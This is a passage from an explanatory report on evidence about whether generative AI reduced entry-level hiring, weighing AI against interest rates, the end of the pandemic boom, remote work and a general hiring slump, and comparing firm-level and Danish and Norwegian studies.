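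Unemployment claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and remained above their pre-pandemic level. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in technology industries, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Hyman and colleagues describe these patterns as an early signal and do not attribute them to AI alone. The Next Web (2026) reports no outsized jump in claims for any age group.

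The rise in unemployment claims among Californian graduates does not necessarily contradict the fall in separations at ADP's clients, because the two findings cover different people. The ADP finding concerns young workers and counts everyone who leaves, including the many who quit, while the Californian finding covers all ages but only people who claim unemployment benefits. The Californian figures are also counts rather than rates, so they can rise because more graduates work in exposed occupations.

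Unemployment insurance claims provide very little information about first-time job seekers. To qualify in California, a person must have earned enough beforehand and lost a job through no fault of their own. A graduate who has never worked fails both tests, as does one who has only worked a few hours a week in a café. Someone who quits usually fails the second. Many people who might qualify never apply. In 2022, nearly 75% of unemployed Americans did not file a claim, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Fortune.

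Graduates who do qualify for unemployment benefits can end up in the wrong exposure group. California's EDD, the state agency that pays the benefits, classifies each claim in its tracker by the person's most recent job (*AI and the Labor Market*). If a café lays off a graduate who wants to be a programmer, she therefore counts as a low-exposure worker, as she does in the CPS.

The tracker also counts claims when people file them and does not measure how long they receive benefits. If employers hired more slowly and every claimant took twice as long to find work, the number of new claims would not change.

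## Other explanations for the fall in entry-level hiring

To call the 19% shortfall in young people's employment in exposed occupations an effect of AI, economists need to know how those jobs would have fared without AI, which nobody can observe. They use less exposed jobs as a stand-in. The method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change in exposed jobs, subtracts the change in less exposed jobs and treats the remainder as the effect of AI. The answer is right only if three premises hold:

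1. Without AI, exposed and less exposed jobs would have moved together.
2. Nothing else hit exposed jobs harder in the same years.
3. The fall came when employers began to use AI, or to plan for it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who calculated the 19% from ADP's payroll records, describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Other economists have suggested that the fall in entry-level hiring was caused by higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic boom, remote work or a general slump in hiring.

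### Job advertisements fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the fall in hiring began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They analysed more than 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They interpret the later fall in employment as a delayed result of the earlier cut in hiring, because a workforce shrinks only as people leave and employers do not replace them.

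They also doubt that employers could have adopted AI so fast. Among software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline that the ADP study first reported for young people had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let other companies use ChatGPT's model in their software only since that March, and it began selling a version with data protection for businesses in August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By the third quarter of 2025, the share was still only 12%.

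Those figures miss people who use a chatbot at work on their own initiative, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of US workers use AI. Employers might also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, yet did not change their hiring plans.

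*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the ADP economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, compares young people in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If a software company halves its hiring of everyone, from programmers to receptionists, this comparison shows no effect of exposure. By this measure, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the economists concede that the earlier falls were at least partly due to other causes.

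A decline starting in 2024 fits the spread of AI much better than one starting in 2022, but the within-firm estimates are also the least stable in the study. In the August 2026 version, they still suggest a decline for the two most exposed groups, but their precision varies with the firms included. They also changed more than the simple comparisons when the economists improved their data processing.

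### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet think the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rises explain the timing of the fall in hiring better than AI does. The rises began in March 2022 and totaled more than 5 percentage points by the end of summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher borrowing costs discourage employers from expanding. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance, and professional and technical services as the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. These sectors employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

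Advertisements for jobs exposed to AI fell further than others in early 2020, long before generative AI could have been the reason, which supports other explanations. But ADP records show that hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in others during the pandemic, and advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring.

Following a suggestion from Iscenko and Curto Millet, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation with a measure from Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020), who estimated how strongly employment in each occupation responds to unexpected changes in interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive than others on this measure. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points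 relative to the least exposed fifth without any control, and by 17.8 points with the interest-rate control.

The near-identical result is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. It also groups occupations more coarsely than the AI scores do and gives workers of all ages the same value. If the 2022 rises hurt software and consulting firms in a way that earlier rises had not, the control would not capture that effect, and the estimate would barely change even if interest rates mattered. Under Tucker's separate method, interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in exposed industries.

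Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But even a single cut in hiring would make the gap widen for some time. Suppose that hiring dropped to a lower level in mid-2023 and stayed there, and that 55% of young workers in exposed jobs leave their employers or turn 26 each year. About 80% of the eventual gap would have opened after two years and 90% after three. A gap of 19% in June 2026 would then have been about 17% in July 2025. The actual gap in July 2025 was 15%, so it widened about twice as fast over the following year as a single cut would imply. Something was probably still pushing hiring down, although this calculation depends on the assumed turnover.

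### The end of the pandemic boom

Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs did not move together before ChatGPT. In ADP's longer sample, which starts in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, as the pandemic closed workplaces where nobody could work from home. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The decline measured from the peak is almost twice as large as the decline measured from 2018–19, because 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier rise.

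Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a boom should return employment to its pre-boom level and no lower. The relative position of exposed jobs had returned to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, but it kept falling and ended about 17 points below that level.

Employers who hired too many graduates in 2021, and whose staff rarely quit, might need few beginners for years. Those recruits would now be 26 to 30, so AI-exposed jobs should have gained workers of that age relative to other jobs. In the ADP data, exposed jobs instead lost about 5 points relative to other jobs, which is within the margin of error, so the data show no surplus of former recruits.

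Frank and colleagues find the early deterioration in different data. They use monthly state records of people receiving unemployment benefits, from January 2015 to October 2025. Their measure, unemployment risk, is the number of recipients from each broad group of occupations divided by the number employed in it. This risk is typically 20–80% lower in exposed occupations, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022 and had vanished in some quarters of 2023–25. The risk in exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when an effect of AI should have grown.

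These records count people who are still receiving benefits, so the ratio rises when people search for longer as well as when more lose their jobs. The ratio started from an unusually low level in early 2022, and Frank and colleagues describe the later levels as comparable to those before the pandemic, so part of the rise was a return to normal.

In their regression, the difference shrinks in step with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Without the rate, exposed occupations appear to have a large extra rise in unemployment risk after ChatGPT's release, but this extra rise is no longer statistically significant once the rate is included. The test is limited because interest rates rose steeply only once in those ten years, so anything else that built up during 2022 and 2023 and then persisted would produce much the same result.

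Benefit records leave out most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs. A class that took 10% of all new jobs but 9% of the exposed ones would have a gap of −10%. Over the first two years after graduation, the gap changed in nearly the same way for the classes of 2013 to 2020. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse in exposed jobs, and their shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release.

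The shortfall extends to well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a wider problem than AI. But LinkedIn data can be misleading. In the full sample, graduates from 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than classmates who took other jobs, the reverse of the usual pattern. The reversal disappeared when Frank and colleagues followed each class for the same length of time, 12 months. It had resulted from the shorter period for which they could observe recent classes.

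Frank and colleagues also consider earlier AI tools. GitHub's Copilot, which completes code, became publicly available in June 2022. It could have affected programmers, but not the office, legal and engineering workers whose unemployment risk rose at about the same time.

In 2022, technology firms were correcting a hiring spree, and a change to Section 174 of the US tax code made them spread the cost of software development over five years instead of deducting it at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their estimate barely changes when they exclude computer occupations and is only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms. These results are good evidence against both explanations, but they don't rule out a slump that also hit law firms, banks and consultancies.

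### Remote work

The pandemic also shifted many jobs to remote work, mostly in the same occupations that score high on AI exposure. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to remote work and their exposure to AI. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

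Remote work could discourage employers from hiring beginners because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler express this in a model of an employer's hiring decision. In simplified form, the value of a new junior employee is

*V* = (output − supervision − wage + *λS*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*),

where *λ* is the share of juniors who become senior each year, *S* the value of a senior employee, *r* the rate at which the employer discounts future profits, and *δ* the share of juniors who leave each year. Suppose a junior produces $60,000 a year, takes up $10,000 of senior colleagues' time and earns $50,000. The employer makes nothing on her now and gains only if she stays and becomes senior. If *λ* is 25%, *S* is $50,000, *r* is 5% and *δ* is 20%, she is worth $25,000.

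If working apart raises the cost of supervising her to $15,000 and lowers *λ* to 20%, her value drops to about $11,000, even though her own output and wage stay the same. In the model, higher interest rates could also hurt beginners in particular. If a senior brings in $10,000 a year more than she costs and has a 15% chance of leaving, her value is the $50,000 above. Raising *r* from 5% to 10% cuts the value of a senior by 20% and that of an office-based junior by 27%, because more of the junior's value lies in the future.

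To separate the effects of remote work and AI, Lambert and Schindler assembled data on 243 million new hires from online career profiles and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predict the decline in the junior share of new hires. By 2025, that share had fallen around 5 points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When both are included in the same regression, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

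It is hard to tell which of two such similar measures better explains the fall in hiring. With a correlation of 0.77, remote-work rankings account for about 59% of the variation in AI rankings, leaving 41% to distinguish the two. When two variables are this closely correlated, the better-measured one also tends to pick up some of the other's effect. The remote-work measure comes from what employers offer in job advertisements, while the AI score is a judgement about what software could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. That simulation does not address systematic errors, such as rating a whole class of jobs too high.

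Among firms and regions whose mix of occupations made them equally likely to adopt remote work, those with remote or hybrid job ads in 2021–22 later hired a smaller share of juniors. This evidence on actual remote work is stronger than exposure scores, but employers that went remote may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

In the New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel (2026) finds that the unemployment rate among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. Nearly all of the rise came from occupations that people can do remotely. Emanuel roughly estimates that remote work explains 64% of the increase, or about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points. The pattern persists after accounting for occupations' AI exposure.

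This measures the change since before the pandemic, while the ADP study measures the change since ChatGPT's release. Remote work could therefore explain why graduate unemployment is higher than in 2019 without explaining why young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI was still falling in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence, though limited, of a link between graduate unemployment and remote work in summer 2026, which suggests that the effect of remote work persists.

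Emanuel also has evidence from one Fortune 500 company, which hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it went back to hiring beginners, except on teams spread across several places, where it kept choosing experienced people. An economy-wide slump would not easily produce that contrast within one firm. However, a reader of the post notes that the evidence on mentoring comes from software engineers at an online retailer, whose work may differ considerably from finance or consulting. Another reader suspects that orders to return to the office drove out experienced staff, making room for juniors. The economists reply that employment among older workers shows no such departures.

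Brynjolfsson and colleagues reach a different conclusion about AI. When they control for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure, their estimate falls only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also applied the method of *The Broken Ladder* to the ADP records as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role and the worker's history, while the ADP replication uses age. If a firm stops advertising for a "junior analyst" and hires a 23-year-old as an "analyst", the junior share can fall under Lambert and Schindler's definition but hold steady under the age-based one.

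Jobs that nobody can do from home help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have fairly high AI exposure but have to work on site. Among such jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues again find that young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher. Remote work cannot be the direct cause there, although clerical work was already shrinking before AI.

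The effects of remote work and AI on junior hiring may also depend on each other. The economist David Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in the newsletter Forked Lightning, that remote work split junior office jobs into separate written tasks, which made them easier for software to take over. Suppose that remote work alone would have cut junior hiring by 5% and AI alone by 5%, but together they cut it by 20%. Half of the fall would then come from their interaction, and no regression could determine how to divide that half between them.

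### Why an education control halves the estimate

Controlling for the share of an occupation's workers who have a college degree changes the ADP result most. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth shrinks from 17.9 to 9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Adding the interest-rate and remote-work controls reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not significant. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, the education control alone cuts the estimate from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is also not significant.

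Whether the smaller figure is better depends on what the college share stands for. In the invented example below, young people hold all the jobs.

| Kind of job | Jobs before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly graduates, high AI score | 400 | −20% |
| Mostly graduates, low AI score | 100 | −15% |
| Few graduates, high AI score | 100 | −5% |
| Few graduates, low AI score | 400 | 0% |

Employment falls by 17% in the high-scoring jobs and by 3% in the low-scoring ones, a gap of 14 points. Among jobs with similar shares of graduates, the gap is 5 points.

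Two different histories would produce this table. In the first, a slump in graduate recruitment unrelated to AI cut hiring by 15% in every graduate occupation, and AI cut it by another 5% in the high-scoring jobs. The 5-point estimate is then correct. In the second, AI caused the whole fall. Generative AI is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, so it affected graduate jobs generally, including some that the scores missed. The correct gap is then 14 points, and the control removes most of AI's effect.

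Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The range covers only this one ambiguity, and AI's true effect could be below 9 points if there is another cause that the college share does not capture. The comparison also has little data at the extremes, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%.

Splitting occupations by the share of workers with degrees gives mixed evidence. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment has fallen with only small differences by AI exposure, as one would expect from a general slump in graduate recruitment. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment in more and less exposed jobs has diverged for workers up to age 30, which such a slump cannot easily explain.

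Disrupted schooling during the pandemic may have made it harder for graduates to find work. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 16 to 19 when the pandemic began. If employers find these graduates less well prepared, they may hire fewer of them, and the effect could grow as classes that had more of their schooling disrupted reach the job market. Unlike interest rates, this could explain a gap that is still widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider it a plausible contributor but have no direct measure of graduates' skills.

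Frank and colleagues compared the learning objectives in 3 million course syllabuses with the tasks that language models can do. Among people who started their first job after ChatGPT's release, those whose courses covered more of these tasks had slightly shorter searches. This result and the Census Bureau's finding in *Graduating into Disruption* that graduates with the most exposed majors lost ground can both hold. Frank and colleagues hold the broad field of study fixed, so they mainly compare graduates in the same field whose universities taught it differently, and some computer science graduates, for example, can do better than others even when the whole field does worse.

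### Little hiring and little firing

A general slump in hiring could explain the fall in entry-level hiring without a separate shock to jobs exposed to AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers III and Alice Kassens attribute most of young people's difficulties to the low-hire, low-fire market. Since April 2023, the employment rate of new graduates entering the labour market has fallen by 3.2 percentage points.

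Forsythe (2022) gives a reason why a slump also shifts hiring towards experienced people. Each vacancy costs money to post. When applicants are scarce, an employer takes whoever is suitable, but when they are plentiful, it can hold out for someone experienced. If half of all applicants are experienced, a vacancy with one applicant has a 50% chance of attracting an experienced person, and a vacancy with three has an 88% chance. Beginners are therefore less likely to be hired in a slump even if their work has not changed.

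Hiring has slowed broadly. According to the Economic Policy Institute, monthly hires fell from 4.1% of employment in the year to March 2023 to 3.3% in the year to March 2026, a level last seen in 2013 and 2014. Hiring fell most in leisure and hospitality, and less in the industries where young graduates usually work. In *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, Berger (2026) dates the start of the decline to early 2022 and finds that conditions have worsened for young people at every level of education. Kassens and Rodgers (2025) likewise find in *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* that fewer openings raised unemployment among young adults with and without degrees.

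The Economic Policy Institute counts the rise among those without degrees as evidence against AI, because this group averages −0.61 on an AI exposure scale where young graduates average 1.00 and the average occupation scores 0. Rodgers and Kassens, economists at the St. Louis Fed, reach a different result for people just entering the labour market. Their second article relates unemployment in each state and month to five possible causes. The table shows how many percentage points of unemployment they attribute to each cause between April 2023 and December 2025.

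| | Recent college graduates | New entrants with no more than a high school diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 | +1.23 |
| More advertisements asking for AI skills | +1.68 | +0.21 |
| Shrinking manufacturing employment | −1.60 | −0.64 |
| Changes in the foreign-born population and women's federal employment | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| All five together | +2.18 | +0.74 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | +0.19 |

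Fewer job openings are the largest factor in rising unemployment both for graduates and for 18- to 24-year-olds as a whole, but AI-related demand matters much more for graduates. Among all 18- to 24-year-olds, fewer openings account for 2.9 percentage points of the rise and AI-related demand for 1.1, according to Fast Company Middle East. The actual rise was 3.5 points, so AI's share is about a third.

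These estimates may be unreliable. One is that the decline of manufacturing lowered graduates' unemployment by 1.6 points, which is hard to believe and probably reflects other differences between states and months. Together, the five causes predict a fall of about 1.1 points in graduates' employment rate, about a third of the actual 3.2-point fall.

The AI measure also counts advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning, so it would miss an employer that gave its junior analysts' work to a chatbot without advertising for those skills. That employer would post fewer vacancies, and the regression would attribute the fall in hiring to a lack of openings. The openings measure can therefore pick up part of AI's effect, as the college share can in the ADP data.

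The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of the fall in entry-level hiring, but also that current conditions do not resemble a normal business cycle. Demand for office workers has not collapsed. Job openings rose by 731,000 in April 2026, and professional and business services accounted for 668,000 of the increase, according to Axios' *Career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026). But the hiring rate fell to 3.2% that month.

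### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in where they expect hiring to fall and for how long.

| Explanation | Larger fall in exposed jobs? | Larger fall among the young? | Start | Still growing in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does beginners' work | Yes | Yes | 2023 or later | Yes |
| Higher interest rates | Only if exposed industries are more sensitive | Yes | Spring 2022 | Little |
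| End of the pandemic boom | Yes | Yes, if the boom favoured them | By early 2022 | No |
| Remote work | Yes, because the same jobs are remote | Yes | 2020–22 | Only if employers adjust slowly |
| Disrupted schooling | Yes, because exposed jobs need degrees | Yes | Early 2020s | Possibly |
| General slump in hiring | Only slightly | Yes | 2022–23 | Only if hiring keeps falling |

Of these explanations, only the general slump would reduce hiring with almost no extra loss in exposed jobs. It explains well why young people struggle to find any work, including those who would never have applied for an office job. But it cannot explain most of the 19% gap, even after allowing for young workers who age out of the group.

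The other explanations can all produce a loss that falls mainly on young people in exposed jobs, so that pattern alone does not favour AI over them. The timing is more useful for telling them apart. The fall in job advertisements in 2022 fits interest rates and the end of the boom but not AI, while the continued decline after 2024 fits AI and perhaps schooling. One explanation consistent with most of the evidence is that other forces started the decline and AI later added to it.

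Brynjolfsson and colleagues' strongest evidence that AI is the cause is that young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, rather than those where they use it for help. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, but a longer-running decline in routine clerical work might.

The published shares cannot be added up to show how much each cause contributed, because they describe different changes. Emanuel's 64% refers to the change in graduates' unemployment since 2017–19, the St. Louis Fed's third to the change in unemployment among all 18- to 24-year-olds since April 2023, and Tucker's quarter to the change in employment in exposed industries since ChatGPT's release. Remote work could explain most of the first change and little of the third.

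## Comparing firms that adopt AI, and evidence from other countries

Exposure scores describe occupations, so two accounting firms with the same mix of jobs get the same score even if only one of them uses AI. Difference-in-differences studies of firms instead subtract the change in junior hiring or employment at firms that did not adopt AI from the change at firms that did, so a slump that hits both groups equally does not affect the estimate. Two large US studies use this design. One finds that adopters lost junior staff relative to other firms, while the other finds that the heaviest users of AI gained junior staff.

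### Firms that advertise for AI staff

Firms seldom announce when they begin to use generative AI, so researchers have to infer it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger infer it from job advertisements. They searched about 199 million US advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the employer's work. They count a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025. Only 3.7% of firms (10,433 of 281,111) meet this test, but they account for 16% of the jobs in the data.

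The employment figures come from LinkedIn résumés collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, which show when each person joined and left a firm. Revelio grades every job on a seven-step scale, using the job title and the holder's work history and age, and the study counts the two lowest steps as junior. Junior workers by this definition make up more than half of the staff at non-adopting firms, and they are not necessarily young, since someone can hold an entry-level job at 45.

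Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years. Among junior staff, the relative decline was largest for graduates of mid-ranking universities.

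Junior employment at adopting firms fell most in occupations with high exposure scores, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But these firms had also expanded junior employment in those occupations unusually fast between 2018 and 2022, by about 15% relative to less exposed work. The later fall reversed about half of that gain, so part of it could be the end of a hiring boom. Senior employment in the same occupations rose similarly but did not fall back, which is evidence against a correction that affected all staff.

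Hosseini and Lichtinger also count hires and departures. From the start of 2023, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer junior workers a quarter, relative to other firms, and lost 1.1 fewer. As in the payroll and Census data, junior employment fell because firms hired less, not because more people left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, but they divide by 5.06 hires, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters make about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop is closer to 27%.

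Even 27% may be too high, because this calculation compares changes in the number of hires at firms of very different sizes. If junior hiring fell by 20% everywhere, adopters would make three fewer junior hires a quarter, down from about 15, and other firms would make 0.8 fewer, down from about four. The comparison would show adoption reducing hiring by 2.2 people, even though it had no effect. The 9% estimate for employment uses percentage changes, so it does not have this problem.

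The timing raises another doubt, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only about one in 20 of them had posted an advertisement of this kind. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because hiring fewer people now costs less than dismissing staff later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, so executives were already paying attention to it.

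A separate test, which dates each firm's adoption by its first advertisement, gives little support to that idea. Junior employment did not fall significantly in the eight quarters before the advertisement, when firms would have been cutting in anticipation. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8% lower after two years. These results are hard to reconcile, because junior employment at adopters as a group was already down 9% by mid-2024, when firms that had adopted since ChatGPT's release were less than two years past adoption. At least one of the estimates probably reflects something other than adoption.

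Adopters also differ from other firms in ways that could affect the comparison. They are five times as large on average, and about half of them are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for separate trends in each industry. They also found that adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021. But interest rates never rose as steeply in those years as they did in 2022 and 2023.

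### Firms that pay for AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measure AI adoption by how much firms spend on it. They work at Revelio and at Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, so they can see payments to AI suppliers. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The study covers 21,559 US firms up to February 2026.

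Adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, so the study compares them with firms that adopted later, using the months before those firms adopted. It also divides adopters by early spending per employee. The top third, 1,664 firms, spent an average of $34 per employee a month, and the other 3,969 spent about $3.

Over the two years after adoption, entry-level employment at the heavy spenders was on average 12.0% higher than at comparable later adopters, and total employment was 10.2% higher. The light spenders showed no significant change in either, although the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point. Entry-level covers the same two Revelio grades that Hosseini and Lichtinger call junior, so the studies don't disagree because of different definitions.

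The employment gain at heavy spenders is probably not all due to AI. These firms have only 27 employees on average, and a third of all adopters have venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of other firms. If a start-up raises money, then buys software and hires staff in the same year, the study's estimate includes that hiring as an effect of the software. Comparing them with later adopters does not solve this problem if firms tend to adopt when they are about to expand. The estimated gain in total employment is about 57% by the end of the second year, which is hard to attribute to tools that initially cost $34 a month per person. The gain is statistically significant only in the information sector.

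The heavy spenders also employ few people. By a rough calculation, they had about 16,500 entry-level staff before adopting, so a 12% gain is about 2,000 jobs. The light spenders had nearly 400,000, and the margin of error for their change in jobs runs from about 20,000 fewer to 7,000 more. The study therefore does not show whether adoption raised or lowered the total number of entry-level jobs at these firms.

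The light spenders are closer in size to the adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, which leaves out firms that made fewer than 20 hires after 2020. The margin of error for the light spenders runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of 2%, which excludes a 9% fall in junior employment. But if firms cut junior hiring before they adopt AI, later adopters will have cut it too, and comparing adopters with them will understate the effect.

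### What counts as adoption

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure adoption, as Brookings notes, and the share of firms counted as adopters depends heavily on the measure. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured adoption by asking 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, whether their employer encouraged them to use chatbots. The table compares this measure with those used in the two US studies and in two surveys that Kharazian and colleagues cite.

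| Test of adoption | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| Has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work | 3.7% of US firms, by March 2025 |
| Uses AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau's survey | 17–20% of US firms, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months running | 26% of the firms that Kharazian and colleagues analysed |
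| Encourages staff to use chatbots, according to employees | 43% of Danish workplaces in the survey, late 2024 |
| Uses AI, according to senior executives | About 78% of US firms, November 2025 |

A strict test of whether a firm has adopted AI puts many AI users in the comparison group. At Danish workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use, provide chatbots or offer training, about 40% of workers had still used chatbots for work. At workplaces that did all three, 93% had. If the effect on hiring were proportional to use, a comparison between these workplaces would find only 57% of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge the same weakness in their own measure and expect it to make their estimates too small. A loose test instead counts firms with little AI use as adopters, such as one where a few people ask a chatbot for help with emails.

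Employers' own explanations are an unreliable substitute for these tests. Brookings points out that executives have a reason to credit AI for a hiring freeze that resulted from overhiring after the pandemic.

### When other firms hire the people adopters turn away

Even a perfect measure of AI adoption would not show whether young people find it harder to get work. In the invented example below, 10,000 young people are unemployed, and 2,500 of them find a job in a month. Firms that adopt AI then cut their hires by 10%.

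| Case | Hires by adopters | Hires by other firms | Estimated effect of adoption on hires | Job-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,500 | | 25.0% |
| Only adopters cut hiring | 900 | 1,500 | −10% | 24.0% |
| Other firms hire those whom adopters turn away | 900 | 1,600 | −17% | 25.0% |
| All firms cut hiring by 10% | 900 | 1,350 | 0% | 22.5% |

Comparing hiring at firms that adopt AI with hiring at other firms can misstate the effect on job seekers. If other firms had been short of applicants, they would hire the people whom adopters no longer hire. The estimated effect would then be largest even though the job-finding rate would not fall, though those people might still end up in worse jobs. Job seekers lose most if every firm cuts hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work, but the comparison would then show no effect.

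Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't shows how the two groups differ but not how far the whole market has moved. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, which is why Hosseini and Lichtinger say their 9% estimate does not necessarily apply to the whole economy. Estimating the overall change requires a measure that includes everyone looking for work, such as a job-finding rate.

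### Danish workplaces

The most direct test of whether firms that adopt AI account for the fall in early-career employment comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government records of monthly pay, hours and occupation for all employees at the same workplaces up to December 2024. The records include people who had since left, so the study can measure hires and separations as well as headcount.

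Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%, between October 2022 and December 2024. But this share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, and the make-up of hires and separations changed similarly at both.

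The estimates rule out an effect on the early-career share larger than a third of a percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even if every workplace that encouraged AI use had lost that much, adoption would explain at most 0.14 points of the decline, less than a quarter of it. A 9% fall in early-career jobs, the drop Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior staff, would have lowered the share by almost 0.7 points.

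This conclusion is weaker because some workers use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. Workers are about twice as likely to use chatbots where employers have active initiatives, so if unencouraged use also reduced early-career hiring, the true effect could be up to twice the measured one. That would raise the upper bound to about 0.66 points, close to the size of the American result. Humlum and Vestergaard also accept that employers may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it.

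The survey suggests why adoption might not reduce hiring. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new work, such as checking what the software produced. Chatbot users' earnings did not rise relative to other workers' earnings, but they were more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one. The survey covered only people who already had a job in an exposed occupation, so it cannot show whether chatbots helped or hindered people looking for one.

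### Young workers elsewhere in Europe and in Canada

Most studies outside the United States compare occupations rather than firms. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of every private-sector employee in Norway up to February 2026. Among people aged 21 to 30, employment after October 2022 grew about 2% more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from −2% to +7%. New hires in the most exposed fifth fell 4% relative to the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from −19% to +13%.

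Even a complete count of hires leaves the estimate uncertain, because hiring in each of the 400 or so occupations rises and falls for its own reasons. Before ChatGPT's release, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations swung by 11 to 18 log points, depending on the age group. If unrelated changes since the release were as large as the largest one before it, the true effect on employment at ages 21 to 30 could be anywhere from −38% to +74%.

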